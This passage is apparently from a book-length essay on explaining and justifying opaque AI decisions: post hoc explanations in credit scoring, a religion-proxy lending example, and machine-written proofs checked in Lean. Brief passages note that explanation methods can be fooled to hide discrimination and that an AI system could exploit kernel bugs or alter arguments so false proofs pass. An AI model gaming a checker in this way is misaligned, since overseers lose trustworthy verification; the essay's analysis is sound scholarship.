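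The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't reveal the rule. This model takes off 20 points for a recent move, and another 80 if the person also has a lot of debt. Debt alone takes off nothing. A different model might take off 60 points for a recent move and 40 for a lot of debt. Steve's Shapley values divide the 100 points fairly, but they would be the same under both models, so they can't show which principle the lender applied.

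The result also depends on what counts as a typical applicant, just as the American lender's main reasons depend on the comparison group. Both programs also test the model on made-up applications, including impossible ones, such as one from a 20-year-old with 25 years in the same job. The opaque model may produce strange results in such cases, which affects the explanation but not real customers. Slack and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) that a dishonest developer could exploit this. They built models that discriminated against people in real data but did not discriminate in the made-up cases, and the explanations often failed to reveal the discrimination.

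A lender could avoid these problems by using a readable model like the one Caruana and colleagues trained on the pneumonia records. Babic and colleagues favour such models where they work. Readable models are a realistic option for many lenders because much of the data in a credit application, like the data in those records, consists of named items, such as income and missed payments.

### In defence of post hoc explanations

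The philosopher John Zerilli thinks critics expect too much of explanations. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (2022), he accepts that post hoc explanations are often incomplete and sometimes don't realistically describe how a network computes its answers. He argues that putting intelligibility first is still broadly the right approach, because nobody could use a complete account. In an earlier paper, he and his colleagues argued that people apply a double standard to machines. No one asks a loan officer to describe what happens in her brain, even though the reasons she gives may not be the ones that led to her decision.

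This is a fair reply to anyone who demands every step of a computation, which the Court of Justice does not do. But the reply doesn't excuse an explanation that names the wrong factors. Regulation B requires a human loan officer to disclose the factors she actually considered, so requiring the same of a program is not a double standard.

Another philosopher, Will Fleisher, compares post hoc models to idealisations in science. The ideal gas law falsely treats molecules as points that don't attract one another, but it helps people understand real gases as long as they know when it applies. A simple formula could help Steve understand an opaque score in the same way, depending on what it leaves out. His formula left out the connection between his debt and his move, which was what he most needed to know.

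Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed a method that avoids this problem. The lender tells applicants what small change to their data would have led to a different result, much as the Court of Justice later suggested. In Steve's case, the lender would run the model again with a typical debt, get 580 and tell him that he would have passed with that debt. This explanation is also post hoc, but it doesn't rely on an imitation of the model, so it is exact about that one change. The lender still chooses which change to mention, though, and could just as truthfully tell Steve that he would have passed if he hadn't moved, which wouldn't help him now.

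### Justification without explanation

Babic and colleagues draw a more radical conclusion from the faults of LIME and SHAP. They think that people affected by automated decisions need a right to a justification much more than a right to an explanation, and that an opaque model can be justified even if nobody can explain its outputs.

Their argument depends on the difference between motivating and normative reasons. They give the example of John, who worries that he has caught a blood-borne disease. He donates blood because he knows the donation service will test it and tell him the result. That was his motivating reason, but it does not justify what he did, because his doctor could have tested him without putting anyone else at risk.

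According to Babic and colleagues, properly explaining a decision requires giving the motivating reasons. LIME and SHAP are meant to provide these but can't, because they only build an imitation of the model. They don't reliably provide normative reasons either, since fitting a formula to a model's outputs is not moral reasoning. Justifying a decision requires only normative reasons, which people can work out without looking inside the model.

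Babic and colleagues compare this to an appeal court, where the judge considers whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, not what the trial judge was really thinking. Babic and colleagues also argue that understanding a system is neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting it. Like London, they point out that people trust drugs whose workings nobody fully understands. But if a simple and otherwise fair program for allocating kidneys lowered the chances of patients who drive red sports cars, anyone who understood it would stop trusting it.

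Babic and colleagues hold that an algorithm is justifiable if there is an acceptable ethical justification for how its use distributes expected benefits and harms. In their main example, a program ranks 100 patients who need a kidney. The first 50 places go to white patients in their fifties who are in poor health, and the last 50 to Black patients in their twenties who are in good health. It would be hard to justify the ranking to Tom, a Black patient in 57th place, by appealing to need, likely success or years of life gained. If the order had come from a lottery, someone might defend it as a neutral procedure, though Babic and colleagues think a lottery is normally the wrong way to allocate organs. They conclude that a justification may appeal to the process, the outcomes or both, depending on the context.

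For a loan, such a justification might be that refusing people who are unlikely to repay protects them from debts they can't manage and keeps credit cheap for everyone else. Babic and colleagues think a justification is essential when a hospital rations care, but pointless for each trade by an automated trading system. For decisions in between, people could apply for one. They want humans to do the justifying, because facts about what most people prefer don't settle what is right. They admit that organisations could use justifications merely to placate people, but argue that even a false one puts a claim on record that others can challenge.

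This account fits what many refused applicants want. Steve may care less about how the model weighted his address than about whether it is fair to count a recent move against anyone. But the comparison with appeal courts has a limit, which Babic and colleagues mention in a footnote. An appeal judge would want to know if the trial judge had taken a bribe, because a bribe is a motivating reason and matters however good the written judgment is.

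### Accuracy and accountability

Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, also distinguish whether a decision is right from how a model works. They accept the reliabilist view that an opaque system's reliability can justify *believing* its output, so they think demands for explanation are probably misplaced if their only purpose is to justify that belief.

Smart and colleagues deny that reliability can justify a decision with serious moral consequences. Such a decision must also be open to challenge, and someone must be accountable for it. A prisoner kept in jail longer because of a computer's risk score cannot present extenuating circumstances to the model. The model may correctly predict the rearrest rate among 10,000 people like him, but its prediction can't explain why *he* would be rearrested. They propose surrounding such models with a "wrapper" of human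 procedures that let people contest outputs and hold someone responsible.

Reliabilism is a theory of belief and was never meant to justify keeping anyone in jail, so a reliabilist might reply that this is no objection. But institutions easily assume that if a prediction is justified, so is the decision based on it. In the pneumonia case, accurate forecasts of who would die did not justify decisions about whom to send home.

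Safeguards such as human review are only as good as the information the reviewer has. CK's case had human review, and the City of Vienna still accepted an explanation that seemed to contradict the refusal.

### An accurate score that uses religion

Suppose that 1,000 people apply for the same loan and have the same income, debts and payment history. Half belong to religion A and half to religion B. In the past, 4% of similar borrowers from A and 6% from B failed to repay, perhaps because employers are quicker to dismiss members of B. The lender's opaque model receives no data on religion, but it can distinguish the two groups by applicants' names and where they shop, and it predicts both rates exactly. The lender refuses anyone with a risk above 5%. All 500 members of A get the loan and all 500 members of B are refused, although 470 of them would have repaid it.

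The GDPR forbids automated decisions based on sensitive data such as religion, with narrow exceptions, and American law forbids lenders to discriminate by religion. Computational reliabilism, which justifies believing a system's outputs if they are mostly true, gives the lender no reason to doubt the predictions. Smart and colleagues can say why accuracy is not enough, but their requirement that people be able to contest decisions calls for some explanation after all. A woman from B who challenges the score's accuracy will lose, because it is accurate. She has to challenge its use of religion, which she can't do unless she finds out about it.

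The case is harder for Babic and colleagues. Suppose the lender truthfully tells her that her debts are high for her income, which is a good normative reason for refusing a loan. If a justification needed only good normative reasons, she would have no complaint. But the lender approved 500 people with the same debts, so her debts can't justify treating her differently from them.

Babic and colleagues have a reply, since they suggest that society may hold that race, ethnicity and religion should never enter into a decision, whatever the consequences, and they let a justification depend on the process as well as the outcome. They could also point out that comparing the two groups' approval rates would reveal the problem without anyone looking inside the model. This is right, and it shows that a justification needs much less than a full account of the model's workings. But whether religion made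 the difference is still a fact about the principles actually applied, and moral reasoning about loans in general can't establish it.

LIME and SHAP might not establish it either. Religion is not one of the model's inputs, so they would point to her name or the shops she uses. The lender could also truthfully tell her that she would have got the loan if she had shopped elsewhere. She would see the problem with this only if she knew that people of her religion tend to use those shops. Doctors using XPLAIN did not have to make such inferences, because it gave its reasons in terms of causes they understood.

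She can't compare the groups herself, because she knows only about her own refusal. The lender could do so only if it knew its applicants' religions. The European Union's July 2026 amendments allow companies to process such sensitive data to detect and correct bias, if this is strictly necessary and they protect the data. The amendments don't require a company like this lender to check for bias. If neither the lender nor a regulator checks, she will probably spend her appeal arguing about her debts.

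## Machine-written proofs: principled outputs from opaque systems

Opaque systems can now write mathematical proofs, which give readers an argument to examine. An applicant refused by an opaque lending model has no such argument. A proof derives its conclusion from axioms, the statements mathematicians take as starting points, and has been the model of justification by principles since Aristotle described scientific demonstration. A correct proof therefore gives its readers a derivation from principles, even if nobody understands the machine that wrote it.

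### A puzzle about clocks

One such proof settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns puzzles like this one. Ann, Ben and Cal each have a clock that shows only whole hours. According to three clues, Ben's clock is 2 hours ahead of Ann's, Cal's is 5 hours ahead of Ben's, and Cal's is 7 hours ahead of Ann's. All three clues can hold, as when the clocks show 12, 2 and 7. If the last clue said 8 hours, at most two of the clues could hold.

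Computer scientists call this a unique game because, once you set one clock, each clue about it allows only one setting for the other clock. When all the clues are consistent, you can solve the puzzle by setting one clock and following the clues to the rest. But if 1% of a million clues are wrong, the errors spread, and it is hard to tell which clues to discard.

Khot conjectured that even telling very good puzzles from very bad ones is hard. If he is right and the clocks have enough hours, no efficient method can distinguish puzzles in which at least, say, 99% of the clues can hold together from puzzles in which at most 1% can, unless there is also an efficient method for a huge class of other problems. Most computer scientists think there is no such method.

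The proof gives an efficient method for turning any 3SAT problem into a unique game, as the exact statement reproduced in *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) shows. In 3SAT, a standard hard problem, the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". If the 3SAT problem has a solution, at least 99% of the clues in the game can hold, and if it has none, at most 1% can. Anyone who could quickly tell the two kinds of game apart could therefore quickly solve 3SAT.

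The theorem also sets limits for more practical problems, such as splitting the members of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. An efficient algorithm from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum number of such links. The Unique Games theorem implies that guaranteeing any higher percentage is as hard as 3SAT.

### The release and the first readers

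OpenAI published the proof on 6 October 2026 along with several hundred other results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes them to an unreleased internal model and says that an average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of them came from a single prompt to a single agent. Some of the papers, including the Unique Games paper, came with a version that a computer can check. OpenAI warned that some of the others could have problems, and it has since retracted three of them because of a sign error.

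The next day, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs. He also published the first reactions of his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof of the conjecture for as long as he had known her. She found the paper so badly written that she could not read it without an AI's help. It cited earlier work without discussing why that work could be used despite known impossibility results. She described the central construction as "a completely new bizarre code" and "some alien craziness", but thought people had a lot to learn from it. She still suspects that a proof using a more natural code exists.

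Within weeks, other readers had begun to identify the ideas. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) describes the new code as a rule that reads a short message from a longer string of bits. A test adds random noise to the string. The noise rarely changes the message, so honest answers nearly always pass. But it mostly wipes out answers that depend on the string in complicated ways, and an existing theorem can handle the remaining simpler ones. Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) reports that Fortnow also asked Anthropic's Claude for a better-written version of the proof and got one.

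### How Lean checks a proof

The computer-checkable version is in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics. A Lean file contains definitions, formal statements and proofs. For example, Lean defines the natural numbers as 0 and whatever you get by repeatedly applying *succ*, which means "the next number after". So 1 is succ 0, and 2 is succ (succ 0). Two rules define addition:

- *n* + 0 = *n*
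- *n* + succ *m* = succ (*n* + *m*)

The formal statement might be 2 + 2 = 4. Its proof is another expression, called a *proof term*. Here the term is just `rfl`, short for reflexivity, which claims that both sides come to the same thing when worked out. A small program called the *kernel* checks this by applying the definitions:

2 + 2 = succ (2 + 1) = succ (succ (2 + 0)) = succ (succ 2) = 4

If the statement were 2 + 2 = 5, the kernel would reject the same term.

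Statements about all numbers take more work. The first rule of addition gives *n* + 0 = *n*, but neither rule directly gives 0 + *n* = *n*, and nobody can check every number in turn. The proof is therefore a function that can build a proof for any number:

```
theorem zero_plus : ∀ n : Nat, 0 + n = n
  | 0     => rfl
  | k + 1 => congrArg Nat.succ (zero_plus k)
```

The top line is the statement. The next line covers 0, where the first rule gives 0 + 0 = 0. The last line covers every later number. It takes the proof that 0 + *k* = *k* and applies succ to both sides, which gives succ (0 + *k*) = succ *k*. The left side equals 0 + succ *k* by the second rule, so the statement also holds for the number after *k*.

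The kernel checks the Unique Games proof in the same way, although that proof fills 475 files. According to *What the Machine Invented*, the files also prove from scratch several earlier theorems that the argument depends on. The check does not depend on who wrote a proof term or how they found it.

### What a reader still has to trust

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check that the formal statement matches what its author meant. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*. This statement is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The mistake is fairly harmless, since nobody can prove a false statement. It would be worse if the condition on *n* were accidentally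 "at least 3 and less than 3". No number meets that condition, so the statement would be vacuously true and Lean would accept a trivial proof of it.

Xena Project points out that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it always did, but someone who saw only that a paper "came with Lean code" might assume that the code stated the theorem. The Unique Games files do contain the full statement.

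Reading a formal statement can be a large job. The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that the company Axiom has had checked in Lean, takes about 5,600 lines of definitions to state. The Xena Project's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all. The best evidence that the definitions are right may be that Lean accepts the proof.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that an AI translating an English proof into Lean can change the argument until it compiles, so a successful check does not show that the English proof is correct. They give OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow as an example of a mismatch between the two versions. If the formal statement is right, the theorem is still proved. But people who study the English version may be learning an argument that no one has checked, much as a language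 model can explain a correct sum by a method it didn't use.

Readers also have to trust the kernel. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of numbers, and Lean accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof exploited a missing check in the kernel. A week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, also accepted the proof because of a different bug. Lean's developers issued a fix within an hour of the bug report.

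De Moura, who created Lean, concludes that independent checkers are still worthwhile, since the false proof needed two separate bugs to get through. But Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a kernel had missed, and he would prefer to keep more of the machinery out of the kernel. By October, Lean came with four additional checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote one of them, under close human supervision, together with a proof that it is consistent. The original kernel checked that proof, which also assumes that a standard theory of sets is consistent. Trust in Lean therefore still rests on assumptions, but they are few, public and the same for every theorem. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts how people used the new checker in November on the AI-written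 proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### An unreliable author and a reliable check

A proof checker lets people justify the output of a system they don't understand and can't rely on. Suppose a system writes 1,000 attempted proofs of correctly stated theorems, and only 10 are right. The checker accepts those 10, and it also accepts one bad attempt in a million. On average, it will accept about 0.001 bad proofs along with the 10 good ones. An accepted proof then has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, even though 99% of the system's attempts are wrong.

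The system that writes the proofs is usually wrong, so Durán's computational reliabilism can't use that system's reliability to justify believing a proof that the checker has accepted. Durán could reply that the algorithm includes the checker. That seems reasonable, but then almost all of the reliability comes from the checker, which is the part people understand.

The calculation assumes that bad proofs are random mistakes. A system that searched for bugs in the kernel could get bad proofs accepted much more often than one time in a million, just as the adversary trained against KataGo found a weakness that ordinary opponents had missed. Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone asked it to, but the possibility is one reason to build better checkers.

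A mathematician who works through an accepted proof has a principle-based justification that doesn't depend on the system. Someone who knows only that Lean accepted the proof has strong evidence that a derivation from the axioms exists, but cannot give that derivation. That person is in much the same position as a biologist who trusts AlphaFold because of its record, except that they could also work through the proof themselves if they had the time and ability.

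### The four colour theorem

Philosophers argued about this second kind of reliance long before AI systems wrote proofs. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They showed that the smallest map needing five colours, if one existed, would have to contain at least one of more than 1,400 arrangements of regions. For each arrangement, a computer then verified that a four-colouring of some smaller map would lead to a four-colouring of any map containing the arrangement, so no such map could be the smallest needing five. This took over a thousand hours of computing, and nobody could repeat it by hand.

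Thomas Tymoczko objected in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that a proof has to be *surveyable*, meaning that a mathematician can go through it from beginning to end and see that it is right. No one had surveyed the whole proof of the four-color theorem. Mathematicians believed the crucial part because a computer had run a program, and that kind of evidence is more like the result of an experiment. Tymoczko concluded that anyone who accepts the theorem as proved has changed the concept of proof.

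Tymoczko illustrated this with a story about Martian mathematicians and a genius called Simon. Simon first publishes ordinary proofs, then starts to write that a proof is too long to include but that he has checked it himself. His results keep turning out well, so the Martians begin to accept "Simon says" as a proof. Tymoczko thought we have better reasons to trust computers than the Martians have to trust Simon, but that trusting either is an appeal to authority.

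Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that people need to survey a proof to *recognise* it as one, but that their surveying it is not what makes it a proof. On his view, computers changed how mathematicians check proofs but not the concept of proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker answered that traditional proofs also depend on experience. A mathematician who relies on a long hand calculation assumes that whoever did it made no mistake.

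Human proofs do contain mistakes. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) describes a key theorem in the classification of finite simple groups that is true although its proof was wrong. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE* (Lu, Deng et al., 2026), AI agents translated a published proof in quantum complexity theory into Lean. The translation required correcting some of the proof's conditions and error bounds, and it produced a slightly stronger theorem.

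In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a proof of the four colour theorem, including the part done by computer, in Coq, a proof checker similar to Lean. Mathematicians then no longer had to trust programs written for this one theorem. Gonthier's proof largely settles whether the theorem is true, but it isn't surveyable. Some newer proofs are much longer. Anthropic had a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem translated into Lean, and the result was 13 million lines long. The Xena Project's author had to borrow a machine with 500 gigabytes of memory to check it.

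Teller seems right about what a proof is, and Tymoczko seems right about why most people believe this one. In one respect, Simon is more like OpenAI's model than like Appel and Haken's computer. Appel and Haken devised the argument themselves and knew exactly what they needed the computer to verify, whereas the model came up with its own argument. But unlike Simon, the model supplied its proof.

### The Fields medallists' declaration

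For many mathematicians, knowing that a theorem is true was never the main aim. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) presents a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. It was published on 11 September, shortly before the Unique Games proof but after AI systems had solved other famous problems. The medallists accept that AI can solve such problems, but they consider solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a reliable sign of new ideas, which mathematicians then discussed and simplified until students could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that a large number of quick solutions will cut this process short, and that students will lose the problems on which they develop their skills.

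Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, agrees with much of this. He recalls trying and failing to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11, but discovering a pattern in the differences between powers that helped him years later. But he objects to the declaration's ranking of the two aims. Some mathematicians want understanding mostly because it helps them solve problems, while others want to solve problems mostly because it brings understanding, and he thinks mathematics has benefited from having both.

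Two more replies appeared in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that understanding has always been selective, since mathematicians routinely use theorems whose proofs they haven't understood. He adds that finding a ship's longitude once took great skill, and that nobody regrets that satellites now do it. M. Levent Doğan accepts the distinction between knowing that a theorem is true and understanding why, but points out that universities and journals have spent decades rewarding people for the number of results they publish.

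Nguyen's comparison works for someone who only needs the result, as a sailor needs only the ship's position. It works less well for someone who wants to prove the next theorem, because new proofs often adapt the methods of old ones. The medallists worry that nobody will do the work of understanding AI proofs, which could happen even if the proofs can be understood.

In at least one case, people have followed a process very close to the one the medallists described. The Komlós conjecture is that, given any number of vectors of length at most 1, you can give each a plus or minus sign so that no coordinate of their sum exceeds a fixed constant. The first proof involved an AI research agent. *Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly* (2026) recounts what followed. A further AI-assisted proof lowered the constant from about 7.5 to about 6.9, other mathematicians wrote simplified versions, and Karingula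 and Lovett found a more elementary proof. But this depended on people choosing to spend time on a problem that was already solved.

### Whether a checked proof explains

Even a proof that people can follow may not explain its result. The sum of the numbers from 1 to *n* is *n*(*n* + 1)/2, and there are two well-known ways to prove it:

- *By induction.* The formula holds for 1. If it holds for *k*, adding *k* + 1 gives *k*(*k* + 1)/2 + (*k* + 1), which equals (*k* + 1)(*k* + 2)/2, so it also holds for *k* + 1.
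- *By pairing.* Write the numbers in a row, and write them again underneath in reverse order. Each of the *n* columns adds up to *n* + 1, so twice the sum is *n*(*n* + 1).

Lean accepts both proofs. The pairing shows where the formula comes from, while the induction confirms a formula someone already had. The philosopher Marc Lange has argued that inductions generally don't explain their results, because an induction can start at 5 and work both up and down just as well as it can start at 1. If both inductions were explanations, the formula's truth for 1 would help explain its truth for 5, and the reverse, which is circular. Aristotle's two arguments about the planets differ in the same way, since both are valid but only one explains why its conclusion is true. People who doubt that mathematical facts have a natural order of explanation will find Lange's argument less convincing, but most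 would still rather teach the pairing.

Checking a proof therefore guarantees only part of the old requirement. It shows that a result follows from principles, but not that those principles, in that arrangement, explain it. The Unique Games proof may well contain an explanation. Its account of how noise removes complicated answers and spares honest ones explains why the recipe works, and a specialist could use it to guess what would happen if the code were different. But a reader learns this from the description of the code, not from the kernel's check. As with the cosines in the addition network, someone has to find the explanation and put it into words before anyone can use it.

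### Subjects without a checker

Most of the systems in earlier cases worked on questions that no proof checker can settle. A checker needs a precise statement and agreed axioms from which the answer follows. Mathematics has both, and software sometimes comes close, because a programmer can state what a program should do and prove that the program does it. But the proof depends on assumptions about the world, which may be false. If engineers had assumed that Ariane 5 would fly like Ariane 4, they could have given a valid proof that the velocity in its guidance software would never be too large to store, and the rocket would still have destroyed itself.

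In medicine, a checker could confirm XPLAIN's reasoning from low potassium to a smaller dose of digitalis, but only evidence from patients can show that the program's premise about how low potassium affects the heart is true. Establishing a protein's shape likewise requires measurement. Go, by contrast, has exact rules, so a checker could in principle verify that a move wins, but the number of possible games usually makes such a proof far too long.

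Credit decisions raise a further difficulty because people disagree about what makes one right. A lender could publish its scoring rule in Lean and prove that it had applied the rule correctly to every applicant. The woman who was refused credit because of where she shops would then have a correct derivation of her score, but she would still have to argue that the rule was unfair.
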